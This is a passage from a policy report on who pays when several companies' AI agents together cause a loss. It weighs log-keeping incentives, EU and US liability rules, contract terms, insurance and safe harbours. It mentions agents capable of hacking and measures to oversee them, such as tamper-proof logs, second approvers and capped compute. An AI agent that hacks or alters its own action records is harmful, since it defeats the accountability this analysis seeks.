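| 2 | 3 with a log, 2 without | 3 with a log, 2 without | 3 with a log, 6 without |

If the victim needs proof, keeping a log costs X money and creates evidence against X. All three companies are therefore better off without logs, and the victim recovers nothing. Under the shared presumption, the victim receives compensation, but the companies still have no financial reason to keep logs. X's expected liability is 2 with or without a log, so it saves 1 by not keeping one.

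Only the strict presumption makes logging cheaper than not logging whatever the other two companies do. It is also the least fair, since a company whose log server crashed may pay for someone else's mistake while the company at fault pays nothing. A milder solution is to keep the shared presumption and fine a company more than 1,000 if its log is missing when a loss occurs. This adds more than 1 per job to the cost of not logging. All these figures assume that companies don't falsify their logs.

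Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handover, stating which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. One of her options for dividing the loss is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless the developer can show otherwise.

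In the example, X would then expect to pay 6 per job without logs and 2 with a complete set. The three logs cost 3 in total, so X could pay Y and Z to keep theirs and still spend less. It could also refuse to hand work to agents that keep no log. This puts the burden on the company whose agent chooses the partners, although that company may have built the agent without operating it.

### Missing logs as evidence

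The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to presuming fault when a log is missing. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. Courts must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

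However, the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, so it would not help a business that lost money in the three-company case. The presumption also covers only whether a product is defective, not which of several companies caused the loss.

US federal courts have a narrower rule for lost electronic records. A judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party had a duty to preserve them for litigation and intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule doesn't cover records that never existed, so a company that deletes its logs to hide them takes a greater risk than one that never kept any.

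### Logging duties in Europe

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, which develop or market the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, which use the systems and correspond to the operators in this report. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

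Companies don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gave the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026.

Even then, the duties may not settle the three-company case. Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not know which other agents its own agent called, so a complete log of its own system may still not explain the loss. An ordinary software registry would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

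### Proposals in the US Congress

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers that didn't take reasonable precautions would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders.

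The bill was still a proposal on 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill targets hacking, so an operator that merely skipped the registry's security check would probably not be liable under it.

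Hawley expects the threat of liability to change how companies train their agents. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says "maybe they pay a little bit more attention". This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

Other proposals differ on who should pay. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (National Law Review, 2025) summarises the AI LEAD Act, under which the operator, as deployer, could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. This could weaken the operator's reason to run checks, though it could still be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes.

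A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 takes the opposite approach. Developers and deployers that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Each would then have a reason to find out whether the other is careful and can pay its share. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

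Two bills address records and identity. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes an earlier draft that would require companies providing such agents to keep real-time records the user can review, and to get the user's specific consent before passing authority to another agent. These records would help with the three-company problem, but they serve the user, not the other operators.

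The second bill, from the House, would have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards for identifying agents and whoever is behind them. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

### What contracts can add

Companies can agree in contracts to stricter rules than the law requires. An opinion article in the Observer urges large buyers of AI to demand independent test results relevant to their intended use, access to evidence after an incident, and corrective action when agreed controls fail. Buyers would also keep the right to suspend the system while the vendor fixes a problem. Suspension works faster than a lawsuit and limits the damage even if the vendor never pays compensation.

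The article also recommends that no agent be able to alter the only authoritative record of its actions, and that consequential actions require a second approver. In the three-company case, X could write both terms into its contracts with Y and Z, along with a duty to hand over logs after a loss.

Bargaining power determines whose terms apply. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A major bank may negotiate better terms, but a small company probably can't. Blackburn's draft would bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Even without such a law, a contract between a vendor and its customer generally doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

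The Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write a framework for agents that work across organisations. In that framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of deployment: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The registry is an example of the second kind, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance. No organisation can control the whole of such a system alone, and misaligned incentives cause new failures.

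Under the framework, organisations should identify which kind of deployment they have, match their controls to its risks, and then decide whether to deploy at all. They should also recognise where their own control ends and they depend on shared agreements or public infrastructure. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act.

The paper makes no policy recommendations and excludes failures in which the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to. Its framework can therefore help an operator work out which commitments it needs from others, but not how to enforce them.

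### Insurance with conditions

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to run checks. Suppose an operator in the registry faces expected damages of 12 a round if it skips its check. Without insurance, it complies, because skipping gains it only 8. Under a flat-premium policy, it can skip the check and leave the insurer to pay the damages. If the insurer charges operators without evaluation receipts 9 more a round, complying is again cheaper than skipping.

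An insurer therefore needs a way to tell careful operators from careless ones. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, is meant to provide one. According to the Observer article, independent auditors verify compliance and insurers have begun to write policies based on the standard. The article doesn't report whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

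Cyber insurance offers a precedent. According to the article, insurers made multi-factor authentication, a login that requires more than a password, a condition of coverage, and companies adopted it to stay insured. This is the clearest example here of a private rule that changed behaviour, but the article gives no figures, and companies may also have been responding to increasingly common attacks. Insurers can also check a login system more easily than they can check whether an agent evaluated each package properly.

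Voluntary insurance doesn't reach the operators most likely to cause harm, since they can go without it. The panel that Keith describes discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear accidents. The Act requires reactor operators to buy insurance, makes them all contribute after a large accident, and caps their total liability. Sharing costs would give AI companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but each could still leave the monitoring to the others.

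*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require leading AI companies that sell to them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. It also recommends that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from policies, so that companies know whether they are covered before a loss.

### When it pays not to look

The main objection to these rules is that liability can discourage companies from finding out what their agents can do. If a law punishes only companies that knew their agent could hack, a company can become liable by testing its agent. Keeping logs carries a similar risk, because a victim can use them in court. According to the Observer article, companies also have reasons to underreport their own incidents.

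The phrase "had reason to know" in the AI Agent Accountability Act partly addresses this objection, because it covers developers that ignored obvious warning signs. But a developer that avoided testing could still argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

Another answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and the protection should not leave nobody liable. These safe harbours would make it safer for outsiders to look for problems, but would not by themselves protect an operator whose own logs show it was at fault.

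*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the people affected by an agent jointly decide whether it may run, and special hardware limits its computing power accordingly. The deployer posts a bond that it can forfeit, but its liability is capped if it stays within the authorised limits and can prove it. The cap is meant to make deployers willing to accept outside control, but no experiment has tested whether it would.

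The three-company example shows when a cap on damages would encourage logging. If the victim needs proof and at least one of the other companies keeps no log, even complete immunity would not persuade X to keep one, because a log costs 1 and having no log costs nothing. Under the shared presumption, having no log costs 2, so a cap below 3,000 for companies with logs would make logging cheaper. With a cap of 1,500, for instance, X would expect to pay 1 for the log and 0.5 in damages.

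This incentive reduces the victim's compensation. If all three companies keep logs, the victim of a 6,000 loss recovers only 1,500, unless insurance covers the rest. The company at fault also has less reason to prevent the loss. Limiting the cap to companies that ran every required check would preserve some of the incentive to prevent losses. Fining companies for missing logs instead would avoid the problem because it would leave compensation intact.

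Companies can also share information about failures without exposing themselves to lawsuits. Since 2002, financial firms have pooled anonymised records of fraud, system failures and other losses through an association called ORX, whose banking database now holds more than a million events. The Observer article proposes the same for AI incidents. Such a pool could help insurers set premiums and help operators learn which checks prevent losses, but a court couldn't use an anonymous record to decide which of three companies should pay.
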